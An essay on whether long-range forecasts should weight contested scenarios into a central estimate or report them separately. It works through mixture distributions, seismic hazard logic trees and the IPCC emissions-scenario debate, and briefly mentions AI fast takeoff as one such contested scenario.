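# Alternative scenarios in long-range forecasts: weighting them into the estimate or reporting them separately

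## What a central estimate is, and two ways to treat a rival scenario

Forecasters usually present a long-range forecast as a single number or line on a chart, such as the sea level in 2100, an economy's growth over the coming decades, or the year in which machines will do most jobs as well as people. This is their central estimate. There are other scenarios they think are possible, and informed people disagree about how likely some of these are or how they would come about. A forecaster who takes such a contested scenario seriously can *weight it in*, by giving it a probability and combining it with everything else into one forecast, or *report it separately*, by leaving the central estimate unchanged and publishing the scenario's results beside it.

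Climate scientists and central banks have faced this choice for decades. In AI forecasting it comes up mainly over *fast takeoff*, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or a very few years, usually because AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Writers define the thresholds differently and disagree sharply about how likely such a rise is. If it happened, a forecast of economic growth or employment that left it out could be very wrong, so it matters whether forecasters weight it into their published estimate or report it separately.

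### Mean, median and mode

Suppose an economist has to forecast an economy's annual growth several decades from now. In the main scenario, the economy carries on much as before, and the economist's uncertainty about growth follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. About two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean, here between 1.5% and 2.5%. In the rival scenario, a new technology transforms production, and growth has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

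The economist could reduce a distribution to one number in several ways. The mean is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The median is the value with half the probability below it and half above. The mode is the most likely value, where the curve peaks. Percentiles extend the median to other splits. The 90th percentile, for example, has 90% of the probability below it and 10% above.

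On a bell curve the mean, median and mode are the same number, so an economist who believes only in the main scenario can publish "2%" without saying which one it is. In *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a growth forecast that Federal Reserve staff had made in December 2007, working from a point forecast and a 70% interval. They treated the point forecast as the median and fitted a symmetric curve around it, so calling it the mean or mode would have given the same curve.

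The choice of summary matters a good deal when the distribution is lopsided or has two peaks. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) argues that a forecaster who must give one number needs to know in advance either how others will score the errors or which summary of the distribution they want. The two most common scoring rules lead to different answers. Under squared error, a miss of eight points is penalised sixty-four times as much as a miss of one point, and the best number to report is the mean, which remote outcomes pull towards themselves. Under absolute error, the larger miss is penalised only eight times as much, and the best number to report is the median. The summary and the scoring rule also need to match in forecasts of when something will happen. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) reports a simulation of five made-up forecasters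 in which scoring their medians by absolute error restored a sensible ranking. Absolute error is the wrong rule for scoring means.

Adrian and colleagues note that a point forecast often has to state both what is most likely and what matters for a decision. These differ when a rival scenario has a modest probability but an enormous effect.

### Scenarios and conditional forecasts

Analysts at the RAND Corporation borrowed the word "scenario" from film and theatre in the 1940s and 1950s for their crisis exercises, because it meant a brief sketch of a story with only enough detail to convey plot and character. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* defines a scenario as a description of potential future conditions, developed to inform decisions under uncertainty. Such scenarios cover many features of the future at once, leave out most of the detail, and usually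 come in sets. The term "scenario" normally implies less confidence than "projection", which in turn implies less than "forecast" or "prediction", but a scenario still has to be likely enough to deserve a busy person's attention. The textbook chapter OTexts' *Scenario forecasting* likewise does not treat it as a defect if a forecast built on a scenario has a low probability of coming true.

A *conditional forecast* describes what will happen if a stated scenario comes true. An *unconditional forecast* takes account of every scenario the forecaster believes possible; AI forecasters often call it "all-things-considered". Adrian and colleagues think that a central bank's central estimate, or baseline, is conditional, just like the alternatives around it, and their reasoning applies more widely. They write the staff's baseline as p(y | A₀, M₀), the distribution of outcomes y given a set of assumptions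 A₀ and a model M₀. An alternative scenario has the same form, with other assumptions and sometimes another model.

The economist's 2% is the growth to expect if the main scenario holds. It is the overall expected growth only if the economist gives the rival scenario zero probability.

### The mixture

To weight the rival in, the economist forms a *mixture distribution*:

F(x) = (1 − w)·F_main(x) + w·F_alt(x)

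Here x is any growth rate, and F(x) is the overall probability that growth is at or below x. F_main(x) is that probability if the main scenario holds, F_alt(x) is that probability if the rival holds, and w is the probability of the rival scenario. The formula works like a lottery with two draws. The first picks the scenario, with probability w for the rival, and the second picks a growth rate from that scenario's distribution.

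If w is 15%, the mean of the mixture is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 10 = 3.2% and the median is about 2.1%. The 90th percentile is about 8.7%, compared with 2.6% under the main scenario alone. The table gives the same quantities for other weights.

| Probability of the rival scenario (w) | Mean | Median | Mode | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
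| 15% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| 30% | 4.4% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 11.3% |
| 45% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 12.3% |
| 55% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 12.7% |

Each extra percentage point of probability on the rival scenario raises the mean by 0.08 points of growth, because the two scenarios' means are eight points apart. At w = 15%, the mean is 3.2%, but only about 2% of the probability lies between 3% and 4% growth. About 83% lies below 3%, and about 15% lies above 4%. Neither scenario makes growth of 3.2% likely, so as a description of what the future will probably look like, it is about the worst choice in that part of the range. The mean is still useful for some purposes. For example, if tax receipts rise in proportion to growth, expected receipts depend only on the mean.

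The median, by contrast, barely changes as w rises from 0 to 30%. It reaches only 2.7% at w = 45%, then jumps to 6% by w = 55%. This happens because nearly all the growth rates in the rival scenario are higher than nearly all those in the main one. If the possible outcomes are ordered from slowest to fastest growth, the main scenario's outcomes come first and the rival's come last, and the median is the outcome in the middle. Until the rival has about half the weight, that middle outcome belongs to the main scenario, so it makes almost no difference to the median whether the rival's growth averages 10% or 40%.

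The same rule applies to other percentiles, but at different weights. Only a tenth of the probability lies above the 90th percentile, so it crosses into the rival scenario once w passes about 10%, rising from 2.8% at a weight of 5% to 8.7% at a weight of 15%. A forecaster who publishes the 90th percentile with the median will therefore show a rival weighted at 15% clearly in the upper end of the range, whereas the median alone would barely reflect it.

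The mode is even less sensitive to w. The rival's curve is six times as wide as the main one, so for the same probability it is a sixth as tall, and the combined peak stays at 2% until w reaches roughly 86%. An economist could therefore be fairly sure of the transformation and still correctly report 2% as the single most likely growth rate.

When a forecaster says that the central estimate "blends in" a rival scenario, readers learn little unless they know what kind of estimate it is. A small probability of an enormous outcome noticeably shifts a mean and may dominate it. The same probability can leave a median unchanged to the nearest half a percentage point, even when the forecaster has honestly included the whole scenario in the calculation.

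People also confuse mixing distributions with averaging outcomes. If growth were always 85% of a draw from the main curve plus 15% of an independent draw from the rival one, its distribution would be a single narrow hump around 3.2%, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The mixture has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about which scenario will hold, rather than uncertainty within either one. A reader who sees "3.2%" and pictures mild, slightly faster growth is picturing the narrow hump, which the economist did not forecast.

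For w in the formula to be a probability in the ordinary sense, the scenarios must cover every possibility without overlapping, so that exactly one comes true. Adrian and colleagues use this kind of weighted sum to combine a central bank's scenarios, choosing weights that bring the mixture as close as possible to a separate statistical forecast. They decline, in general, to call these weights probabilities. A high weight means that a scenario helps to match the statistical forecast better than the others on the list do. The weights are probabilities of the scenarios' assumptions only if all the scenarios come from one model and those assumptions cover every possibility without overlapping. Published scenarios often don't meet these conditions, since a set labelled "high", "middle" and "low" may leave some possibilities out.

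### What the forecaster can publish

Suppose the economist believes the rival has a 15% chance. Weighting it in gives a headline of 3.2% if the convention is to publish means, or 2.1% if it is to publish medians, with a range that extends far upwards. The advantage is that the headline gives most readers what they want, which is what to expect given everything the forecaster knows. The drawback is that readers cannot work out from the headline how likely the forecaster thinks the rival is, or how much growth it would bring. A mean of 3.2% fits a 15% chance of 10% growth, a 30% chance of 6% growth or a 60% chance of 4% growth equally well. Those are very different beliefs, and a reader who thinks the rival scenario impossible cannot remove it from the published figure.

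If the economist reports separately, the headline stays at 2% and a second line beside it reads "10% if production is transformed". Both figures keep their meaning, and each can have its own causal explanation. The economist can also attach a probability to the second line. Without one, readers must supply their own, and those who don't will probably take 2% as the unconditional forecast. The harm depends, again, on the kind of estimate. If the economist privately gives the rival scenario a 15% probability, 2% is the right mode and nearly the right median, but as a mean it is too low by more than a third.

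The remaining option is to publish both conditional distributions, the weight w, and the resulting mixture. Readers who disagree about w can then recalculate the mixture themselves. The mean is easy to recalculate in one's head because it is 2 + 8w. This approach takes more space and more effort to read, and the forecaster has to publish a numerical weight for the disputed scenario.

Institutions use both approaches, sometimes within one organisation. Staff at the Federal Reserve Board have long presented their alternative scenarios without probabilities, while staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York weighted each scenario by judgement and combined them into a full distribution, according to Adrian and colleagues. Commercial forecasting firms often attach weights too, because clients want a single figure adjusted for risk.

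### Deep uncertainty

All of this assumes that the forecaster has a value for w. The people who most strongly resist weighting scenarios into the estimate think that for some scenarios no such number exists, or none worth publishing.

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He proposed keeping the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. With risk, someone knows how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics, as an insurer can with house fires. With uncertainty, there is no such group because the situation is too nearly unique. The transformation of a whole economy by a new technology is a clear example.

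Knight observed that a person facing a unique event turns an opinion about it into a probability anyway and treats it like any other. He thought that for somebody dealing with one isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. People who quote him against putting probabilities on unique events tend to leave this out, and it is much closer to a defence of weighting a rival scenario into the estimate than to an objection. If the economist must act on some view of the rival scenario, stating a probability of 15% at least lets others inspect that view.

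The modern term is *deep uncertainty*. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of policy over horizons of up to a century or more, defined it as a condition where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the right model of what drives the future, the probabilities of the important variables, and how to value the possible outcomes. The clause about agreement is the important addition to Knight, because it means uncertainty can be deep even when each party has a definite w, if there is no accepted way to reconcile them.

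On this basis, Lempert and colleagues argued against giving each future a likelihood and averaging. They said nobody can know the likelihood of the events that will shape the far future, and asking experts does not help much because experts consistently underestimate how often they will be surprised. Their other objection was political, since when many groups have a stake in a decision, each will choose the probabilities that favour the policy it already wants, and an average of those probabilities will look more precise than it is.

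I find the political point persuasive as far as it goes, but it cuts against separate scenarios as well.

Whoever draws up the list of scenarios decides which futures are considered, and Lempert and colleagues themselves call the choice of any small number of scenarios ultimately arbitrary. They also concede that averaging has merits, since weather forecasters combine several models into one prediction that is frequently more accurate than any single model's. Even for the long term, they accept using probabilities late in an analysis, once few uncertainties remain. Their own remedy is robust decision making, which involves searching for policies that do tolerably well across a very large number of scenarios.

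They also propose a test that any forecaster can use, which is to ask how much the probabilities would have to change before the conclusion did. Suppose a planner would act differently if growth exceeded 4%. A planner who uses the mean would switch once w passed 25%, while one who uses the median would switch only at about 51%. If everyone in the dispute gives the rival scenario a probability between 5% and 20%, neither planner needs to settle who is right.

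### Why people contest a scenario

People dispute scenarios for different reasons, and these reasons affect w and F_alt differently. Three of them appear in the dispute over World3, an early-1970s computer model built for the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*. World3 simulated population, industry, food, resources and pollution for up to a century, and its runs had a strong tendency to end in collapse. Lempert and colleagues review the critics' objections.

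Some critics replied that people would act, as societies often do when they see a problem growing, for instance by limiting industrial growth or slowing population growth. A scenario contested on this ground depends on human choices, and its w is a forecast of somebody's decision. An outside investor may reasonably want that forecast. A government about to make the decision needs to know what follows if it acts and what follows if it doesn't. It can't learn either from an average of the two weighted by an outsider's guess at its own behaviour. Publishing the forecast can also change the decision, which is sometimes the purpose of publishing it.

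Economists objected instead to World3's mechanism, which left out prices. In real markets, a scarce resource becomes more expensive, people use less of it or find substitutes, and capital moves to where it is needed. These responses might avert the collapse. In this dispute, each camp can write down a model and run it, but they disagree about which model resembles the world. So w measures confidence in a theory, and evidence can in principle shift it.

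The figures a forecaster publishes affect how visible a disagreement is. Suppose two economists in the growth example disagree only about w, the probability of the rival scenario, which one puts at 2% and the other at 40%. Their means are 2.2% and 5.2%, but their medians are 2.0% and 2.5%, so a reader who saw only the medians would conclude that the two more or less agree. Their conditional forecasts are identical, which shows that they disagree only about w. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program advised that disagreements that survive careful examination can be reported as alternative scenarios. It warned against suppressing them by picking a winner or splitting the difference, which is what averaging the two economists' forecasts would do.

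Another objection to World3 was that no modeller could have included what mattered most. Someone using the same model in the late nineteenth century would have predicted catastrophe for the twentieth, because nobody in 1900 could have foreseen the Green Revolution in agriculture. Knight had also allowed for this, in a category of events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to predict them can hardly be called an error of judgement. When no model covers a scenario, the forecaster may still be willing to give it a weight w, but has no curve F_alt to multiply by that weight.

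*Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, partly fixes this problem by adding a "backstop" to the mixture. This is an artificial extra scenario, usually a deliberately over-wide version of the average of the others, which stands in for whatever the list has missed. A large weight on the backstop is a sign that the named scenarios leave out risks that the statistical forecast contains. However, the backstop gives little indication of whether the missing scenarios would raise or lower the estimate. If the economist's mixture is given a backstop centred on 3.2% with a weight of 5%, and the other weights shrink in proportion, the spread grows but the mean stays at exactly 3.2%.

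All of these objections apply to fast takeoff. Whether it happens depends partly on whether companies and governments choose to hand AI research over to AI systems. Its mechanism is disputed, because faster research might feed on itself or might run into bottlenecks such as computing power and the time that experiments take. And no model tested against experience covers an economy that contains far superhuman AI. A forecaster can form a considered opinion about w from the first two issues and still have very little basis for estimating F_alt.

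## Earthquake hazard: rival models weighted into one number

Earthquake engineers have weighted rival models into a single estimate since the 1980s. Designers of a nuclear power station need to know how strongly the ground beneath it might shake, including in earthquakes so rare that nobody has recorded one nearby. Seismologists have several models that give different answers. Checking the models properly against events would take thousands of years of data, and historical records often cover only a few centuries, so engineers combine them.

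### From faults to a hazard curve

Their method, probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, goes back to a 1968 paper by Allin Cornell. It estimates how often shaking at a given site will exceed a given strength. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023) set out the calculation in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*.

The analyst begins with an earthquake rate model, which lists the faults or zones that could affect the site and the rate at which each produces earthquakes of each size. Many of these models use the Gutenberg–Richter law:

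log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm

Here N(m) is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more, and a and b are constants for the area. The constant b controls how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get bigger, and small disagreements about it matter. In a zone with one earthquake of magnitude 5 or more each year, an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more happens about every 63 years if b is 0.9 and about every 158 years if b is 1.1.

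The analyst also needs a ground-motion model, which estimates the shaking at the site from an earthquake of magnitude M at distance R. In a simple form, it is:

ln PGA = cM − d·ln R + e ± ε

PGA is peak ground acceleration, usually given as a multiple of g, the acceleration due to gravity. The constants c, d and e describe the site, and ε accounts for scatter, because two earthquakes of the same size at the same distance do not shake a site equally hard.

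To combine the models, the analyst takes each possible magnitude and distance, works out the chance that the shaking would exceed a chosen level, and multiplies it by the probability of that magnitude and distance. Adding up the results and multiplying by the yearly number of earthquakes gives how many times a year, on average, shaking exceeds that level. Repeating this for every level from weak to violent produces a *hazard curve*. A common reference point is the level of shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, which is exceeded about once in 475 years on average.

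A single hazard curve accounts for chance in where and when earthquakes happen and how hard they shake the site, which seismologists call aleatory uncertainty. It does not account for epistemic uncertainty, the doubt about whether the rate model and the ground-motion model are right.

### The logic tree

Analysts handle that doubt with a *logic tree*, which forks wherever they must choose between models or between values of a constant. They give each branch a weight, and the weights at each fork add up to one. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, gives a small example with two rate models weighted 0.6 and 0.4. The first model forks again into three values for one of its constants. If one of those values has a weight of 0.5, the path through it has a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Each complete path has its own hazard curve, and the mean hazard is the weighted average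 of all the curves, the same mixture calculation as in the economist's growth forecast.

Suppose a tree has just two paths. For shaking of a certain strength, one model gives an annual exceedance probability of 1 in 1,000, and experts give that model a weight of 0.1. The other model gives 1 in 100,000 and has a weight of 0.9. The mean is

0.1 × 1/1,000 + 0.9 × 1/100,000 = 1.09 in 10,000

About 92% of this figure comes from the model that the experts think is probably wrong. The median is 1 in 100,000, the same as the favoured model's estimate. The table shows the results for other weights, with probabilities in units of 1 in 100,000 a year.

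| Weight on the high-hazard model | Mean | Share of the mean from that model | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 84% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 92% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 96% | 1 | 100 |
| 60% | 60.4 | 99% | 100 | 100 |

In the growth example, the rival scenario's mean was five times the main one's. Here the ratio is a hundred, so even a 1% weight on the high-hazard model roughly doubles the mean. Revising the favoured model has little effect. With a 10% weight on the high-hazard model, cutting the favoured model's figure to a tenth would lower the mean by only about 7%, while halving the high-hazard model's figure would lower it by about 46%. Studying the high-hazard model, which most experts doubt, is therefore the better way to improve the published number.

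### Mean or percentile

Whether a power station meets a safety standard can depend on the choice between the mean and the median. If a regulator required an annual probability below 1 in 10,000, the station in the example would narrowly fail on the mean and pass easily on the median.

Seismologists argued over this in 2005. Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer favoured describing the hazard by percentiles (or fractiles) of the tree's results. Engineers who do this usually choose the 85th or 90th percentile, according to Zanetti. One advantage is that the designer chooses the margin of caution openly, whereas the mean can fall at almost any percentile. In the table, when the high-hazard model has a weight of 5%, the mean lies above 95% of the distribution. But percentiles can jump, as in the growth example, and here the 85th rises a hundredfold once that model's weight passes 15%.

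Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro disagreed in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, arguing that if a decision requires a single representation of the hazard, the mean is always preferable to a fractile because it fits modern interpretations of probability and the precedents of safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. In the two-branch example, if the shaking would cause $1 billion of damage, the mean gives an expected loss of about $109,000 a year. An owner who used the median would put the loss at $10,000 a year and spend far too little on strengthening the building.

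Roger Musson joined them the same year with a short paper, *Against fractiles*. In *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva summarise this camp's position as being that percentiles discard probability and that the mean hazard is the hazard. A National Academies report offers some support by comparing two ways of modelling a region whose faults are poorly known. An analyst can treat earthquakes there as random, or can model an uncertain number of faults with uncertain positions and properties. The mean hazard curve is about the same either way, but the fractile curves differ greatly, because an analyst using the fault model treats much more of the same ignorance as epistemic. A designer who relies on a percentile could therefore get a different answer merely because the analyst classified the uncertainty differently.

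Marzocchi and colleagues nevertheless reject the claim that the mean is the hazard, using coins as an example. Tim has two biased coins, which land heads with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. Tom has three, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If someone randomly picks a boy and then one of his coins before every toss, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run, which is the weighted average. But if someone picks one coin at the start and uses it for every toss, the long-run frequency will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, never 54%. They think a seismic logic tree resembles the second game, because the Earth does not switch between models from year to year.

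This is right about long-run frequencies, but it doesn't weaken the case for using the mean in a single decision. The probability of heads on the next toss is 54% in both games, and a person betting on that toss needs to know nothing else. The games differ over many tosses. Suppose 100 similar sites each face the two-branch hazard for 50 years, and the same model is right for all of them. The mean implies about half an exceedance in total, but there will be about five if the high-hazard model is right and almost certainly none if the other is. An insurer covering all 100 sites needs to know both outcomes, which the mean doesn't show.

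In *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2008), Frank Scherbaum and Bommer suggested that it may be more rational to average the strengths of shaking than the probabilities, because design standards usually fix a return period and the strength of shaking is then found from it. Suppose the two models' figures apply to shaking of 0.5 g, and that on both curves shaking ten times rarer is about 3.2 times as strong. For a design probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, the high-hazard model gives 1.58 g and the favoured one 0.16 g. Averaging these with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.30 g. Averaging the probabilities, and then finding the shaking at which the mean probability is 1 in 10,000, gives 0.52 g. The median is 0.16 g, so the same models and weights can produce design figures that differ by a factor of more than three.

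### How experts set the weights

Because so much depends on a minority branch, the people who assign the weights have a good deal of power. In 1989, the Electric Power Research Institute and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory obtained different hazard results for the same nuclear sites in the eastern United States. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) traced the discrepancy to how the two groups had questioned their experts and combined the answers. Its 1997 guidelines set out a replacement procedure. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) reviews that procedure after twelve years of use.

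SSHAC procedures are meant to make experts debate one another, whereas conventional elicitation treats them as independent sources and asks each for a number. In Level 4, the most demanding version, "proponents" present and defend their own models at workshops, and "evaluators" question them and build preliminary logic trees. The evaluators then see how their choices affect the calculated hazard and can revise them. A facilitator combines the final trees, normally with equal weights, and a peer review panel observes the whole process. Level 3 has similar workshops, but a single team does the evaluating. Levels 1 and 2 cost less and don't require workshops.

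The evaluators must represent the "center, body, and range" of the interpretations that the informed technical community would hold. Loosely, the centre is the median of the credible models, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is how far the credible models extend. "Informed" refers to what other specialists would think if they had seen the same data and gone through the same discussions. An evaluator who privately gives a model no chance may therefore still have to give it weight, because well-informed colleagues would. Zanetti explains that the experts need only accept that the combined distribution represents them as a group or, more weakly, that it represents the scientific community. They don't have to agree on which model is correct, or even share one probability distribution.

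This is a sensible way to stop one forceful expert from settling the answer, but Hanks and colleagues admit that neither the guidelines nor the experience of using them has supplied a measure of whether a study has captured the community's views. Zanetti and colleagues worry that once a group has merged many judgements, the result may be "no one's model", with no individual who can answer for it.

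### PEGASOS and Yucca Mountain

PEGASOS, a four-year study completed in 2004, applied Level 4 to Switzerland's four nuclear power sites after the Swiss regulator required it. Four teams of three experts assessed where and how often earthquakes occur. Five experts working individually assessed ground motion, and another four assessed how the soil and rock at each site would amplify the shaking.

Even if each panel's models have equal weights, the ground-motion expert with the highest hazard estimate has the most influence on the mean. Each of the five experts has a 20% share. Suppose four of them agree and the fifth arrives at a hazard ten times theirs. The mean will be 2.8 times the majority's figure, and the fifth expert's model will supply about 71% of the mean. The median will equal the majority's figure.

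These shares are invented, and real ones are hard to trace in practice. Hanks and colleagues point out that a separate tree for each evaluator lets analysts follow that person's effect on the final hazard. But the trees in past studies had on the order of 10²⁰ possible combinations of branches, too many to calculate one by one. For ground motion, PEGASOS replaced the experts' trees with a simpler composite tree that was meant to preserve their centre, body and range. Analysts cannot track how a single original branch affects the composite's result, so a reader who thinks one expert's branch is mistaken cannot remove it and see how the result changes.

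In a study for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, six teams of three experts assessed the earthquake sources and seven individuals assessed ground motion. When analysts extended the 1998 results to an annual probability of 10⁻⁸, or once in 100 million years, they obtained extremely large ground motions. At such low probabilities, the unlikely end of the experts' distributions determined the result, and the experts had little evidence about that end. PEGASOS responded by setting maximum values for ground motion, and the U.S. Department of Energy funded a five-year programme on extreme shaking to study physical limits and fragile rock formations that very strong shaking would have knocked down.

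### Are the weights probabilities?

The case for the mean depends on the weights being probabilities. If a weight of 0.1 means only that a model has some scientific merit, the weighted average isn't an expected frequency, and an owner can't use it to calculate an expected loss.

The two Level 4 studies treated their weights differently. At Yucca Mountain, experts estimated particular quantities, such as the median acceleration 4 km from a fault in a magnitude 6.5 earthquake, so their weights could count as probabilities of those values. This required an enormous number of questions. The PEGASOS experts instead weighted whole ground-motion models by relative scientific merit, which was easier for them to do and for others to follow. Hanks and colleagues report that the facilitator valued this transparency more than having weights that were probabilities. Weighting by merit makes a mean from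 PEGASOS harder to interpret than one from Yucca Mountain.

Branches, like the economist's scenarios, must also cover every possibility without overlapping. *Logic trees*, in the manual for the hazard software OpenQuake, describes general agreement on this, but Scherbaum and Bommer doubted that real trees can meet this requirement. Two ground-motion models with different equations may rest on much the same data, so including both counts one view twice. Leaving one out makes it more likely that the tree misses a possibility. Zanetti and colleagues note that "every possibility" could mean every model that might be right or only every model in the scientific literature. Analysts can cover only the models in the literature, so the weights add up to 100% even though the correct model may be missing from the tree.

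Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replied that these rules are an obstacle only for people who think a branch represents a model as "true". He interprets a weight as the probability that a model is the one analysts should use. This avoids assigning a probability of being true to models that everybody knows are simplified. However, it leaves the argument for the mean incomplete, because a 10% chance that a model is the best available is not obviously a 10% chance that the ground will shake as often as the model predicts.

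Data could in principle correct bad weights through Bayes' rule, which raises the weight of a model that made the observed events more likely. In the two-branch example, a century without an exceedance lowers the weight on the high-hazard model from 10% to only about 9.1%, and a thousand years without one would lower it to about 4%. A single exceedance within a century would raise it to about 91%. Until an exceedance occurs, the published mean depends almost entirely on the weight the experts initially chose. *Physics-Based Seismic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (2026) proposes using more of the available record by adjusting the standard weighted estimate with a "trust function" based on how each model's past errors change with earthquake magnitude. This still requires a judgement about how much can be inferred about the largest earthquakes from errors on moderate ones.

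Zanetti thinks precise weights imply more knowledge than experts have. Experts often give only verbal assessments, which somebody else turns into numbers, and the choice of numbers can raise or lower the hazard estimate. He would rather have experts state ranges for the hazard itself, with more confidence in wide ranges than in narrow ones. The confidence needed for a decision would then depend on the stakes. For the two-branch site, experts might be highly confident only that the probability lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. That range probably reflects their knowledge better, but a designer who needs one number still has to choose a point in it, and choosing the top would mean designing as if the minority model were certain.

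### Current practice

In practice, the mean is usually the single figure published. In a 2021 textbook that Zanetti quotes, Baker, Bradley and Stafford call it the "nearly universal choice" for summarising results. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has issued updated SSHAC guidance on the process behind the figure. The NRC wants future SSHAC studies to follow this guidance, which strengthens the framework for Level 3 but does not invalidate studies done under the earlier versions.

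Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues observe in *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies* that many studies also publish the median and several percentiles beside the mean. The ratio of mean to median is a quick check on how skewed the distribution is, and Aldama-Bustos and Douglas used it as one of four measures when they compared thirty studies of individual sites. In the two-branch example the ratio is about 11. Readers can infer from a ratio that large that some high-hazard branches with little weight supply most of the mean, but they need the separate hazard curves to identify those branches and judge whether they are credible.

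## Greenhouse gas emissions: scenarios published without probabilities

Projecting the temperature in 2100 requires an assumption about how much carbon dioxide people will emit before then. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave climate modellers a range of such assumptions in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES). SRES presented 40 scenarios and deliberately gave none of them a probability, whereas seismologists would have put the rival emissions paths on a logic tree and weighted them.

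### How the IPCC built the scenarios

An IPCC working group appointed the writing team in January 1997. According to the IPCC, the team grew to more than 50 members from 18 countries, including people from six groups that built scenario models. The team reviewed the literature and ran six models under widely varying assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. The terms of reference excluded future policies aimed explicitly at climate change from the scenarios, though the scenarios necessarily contained other kinds of policies (IPCC 2000).

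The team behind the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES) stated that it had no preference among the results. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) summarises the SRES position as follows: nobody can assign a likelihood to any of the scenarios, and the full range best describes the uncertainty. Nebojsa Nakicenovic had led the SRES team.

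There is also a technical obstacle to giving a scenario a probability. Granger Morgan points out in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections* that a scenario is a single line through a continuous space of possible futures, and the probability of any exact line is zero. But a forecaster can give a probability to a range, such as a 10% chance that emissions in 2100 will fall within a stated band around the scenario's path. The obstacle therefore doesn't justify refusing to give probabilities, because the question can be worded to ask about a range.

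The SRES report stated no preference among its scenarios, but other people later assigned weights to them. In 2001, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated every SRES scenario as equally likely and combined them with uncertainties about the climate. The IPCC's range for warming between 1990 and 2100 was 1.4 to 5.8°C, with no probability attached. Wigley and Raper calculated a 90% interval of 1.7 to 4.9°C, assuming no policies to limit climate change. IPCC (2007) called the equal weights the most controversial assumption in Wigley and Raper's assessment.

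Even equal weighting makes the answer depend on how many scenarios the authors happened to write with each assumption. If 30 of 40 scenarios assumed rapid economic growth, a reader who weighted them equally would give rapid growth a 75% chance, even if the authors had written so many only to explore different energy technologies.

### Schneider's argument for probabilities

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had urged the SRES team to supply probabilities but failed to persuade them. He made the argument publicly in *Nature* in May 2001, in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider 2001). According to the paper's summary, people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is.

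Schneider argued that policy analysts need to know how probable an impact is, as well as how bad it would be, to judge how serious it is. If the scenario authors don't provide probabilities, analysts will have to work out implicit ones. The authors know more about the scenarios than most users do, so he thought they should publish their own subjective assessment of the probabilities.

He also showed that the risk of crossing a warming threshold depends on the weights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that warming has a 60% chance of passing 3.5°C by 2100 on a high-emissions path and a 5% chance on a low one. If w is the probability of the high path, the overall chance is 5% + 55% × w. Three people who have read the same scenarios and accept the same climate science can then reach different estimates. Someone who weights the two paths equally gets 32.5%. Someone who regards the high path as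 a worst case and gives it 10% gets 10.5%, and someone who thinks the world is heading there and gives it 90% gets 54.5%.

Wigley and Raper's calculation supports the claim that users will weight the scenarios themselves if authors don't. A later section covers experiments that test this claim more directly by examining how readers interpret scenarios.

The claim that experts will choose better weights is harder to establish. IPCC (2007) reports the argument that experts can use established techniques to control known biases in judgement, while decision-makers assigning probabilities on their own will lack that help. But Morgan, who shares many of Schneider's concerns about scenarios, summarises 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions in which people consistently gave ranges that were too narrow, and he finds the same overconfidence among experts. He thinks IPCC panels may often agree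 on narrower distributions than their members would give individually. An official set of weights could therefore be better informed than an ordinary reader's and still greatly understate the uncertainty.

### The reply from the scenario authors

In July 2001, Arnulf Grübler and Nakicenovic replied in *Nature* with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, which argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of trying to guess which is most likely.

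One of their premises is that nobody can observe frequencies for a century that happens only once. This is true, but Schneider had asked for subjective probabilities, which don't require repeated observations. The premise would also rule out the weights on an earthquake logic tree, since nobody can count how often a particular seismic model is right.

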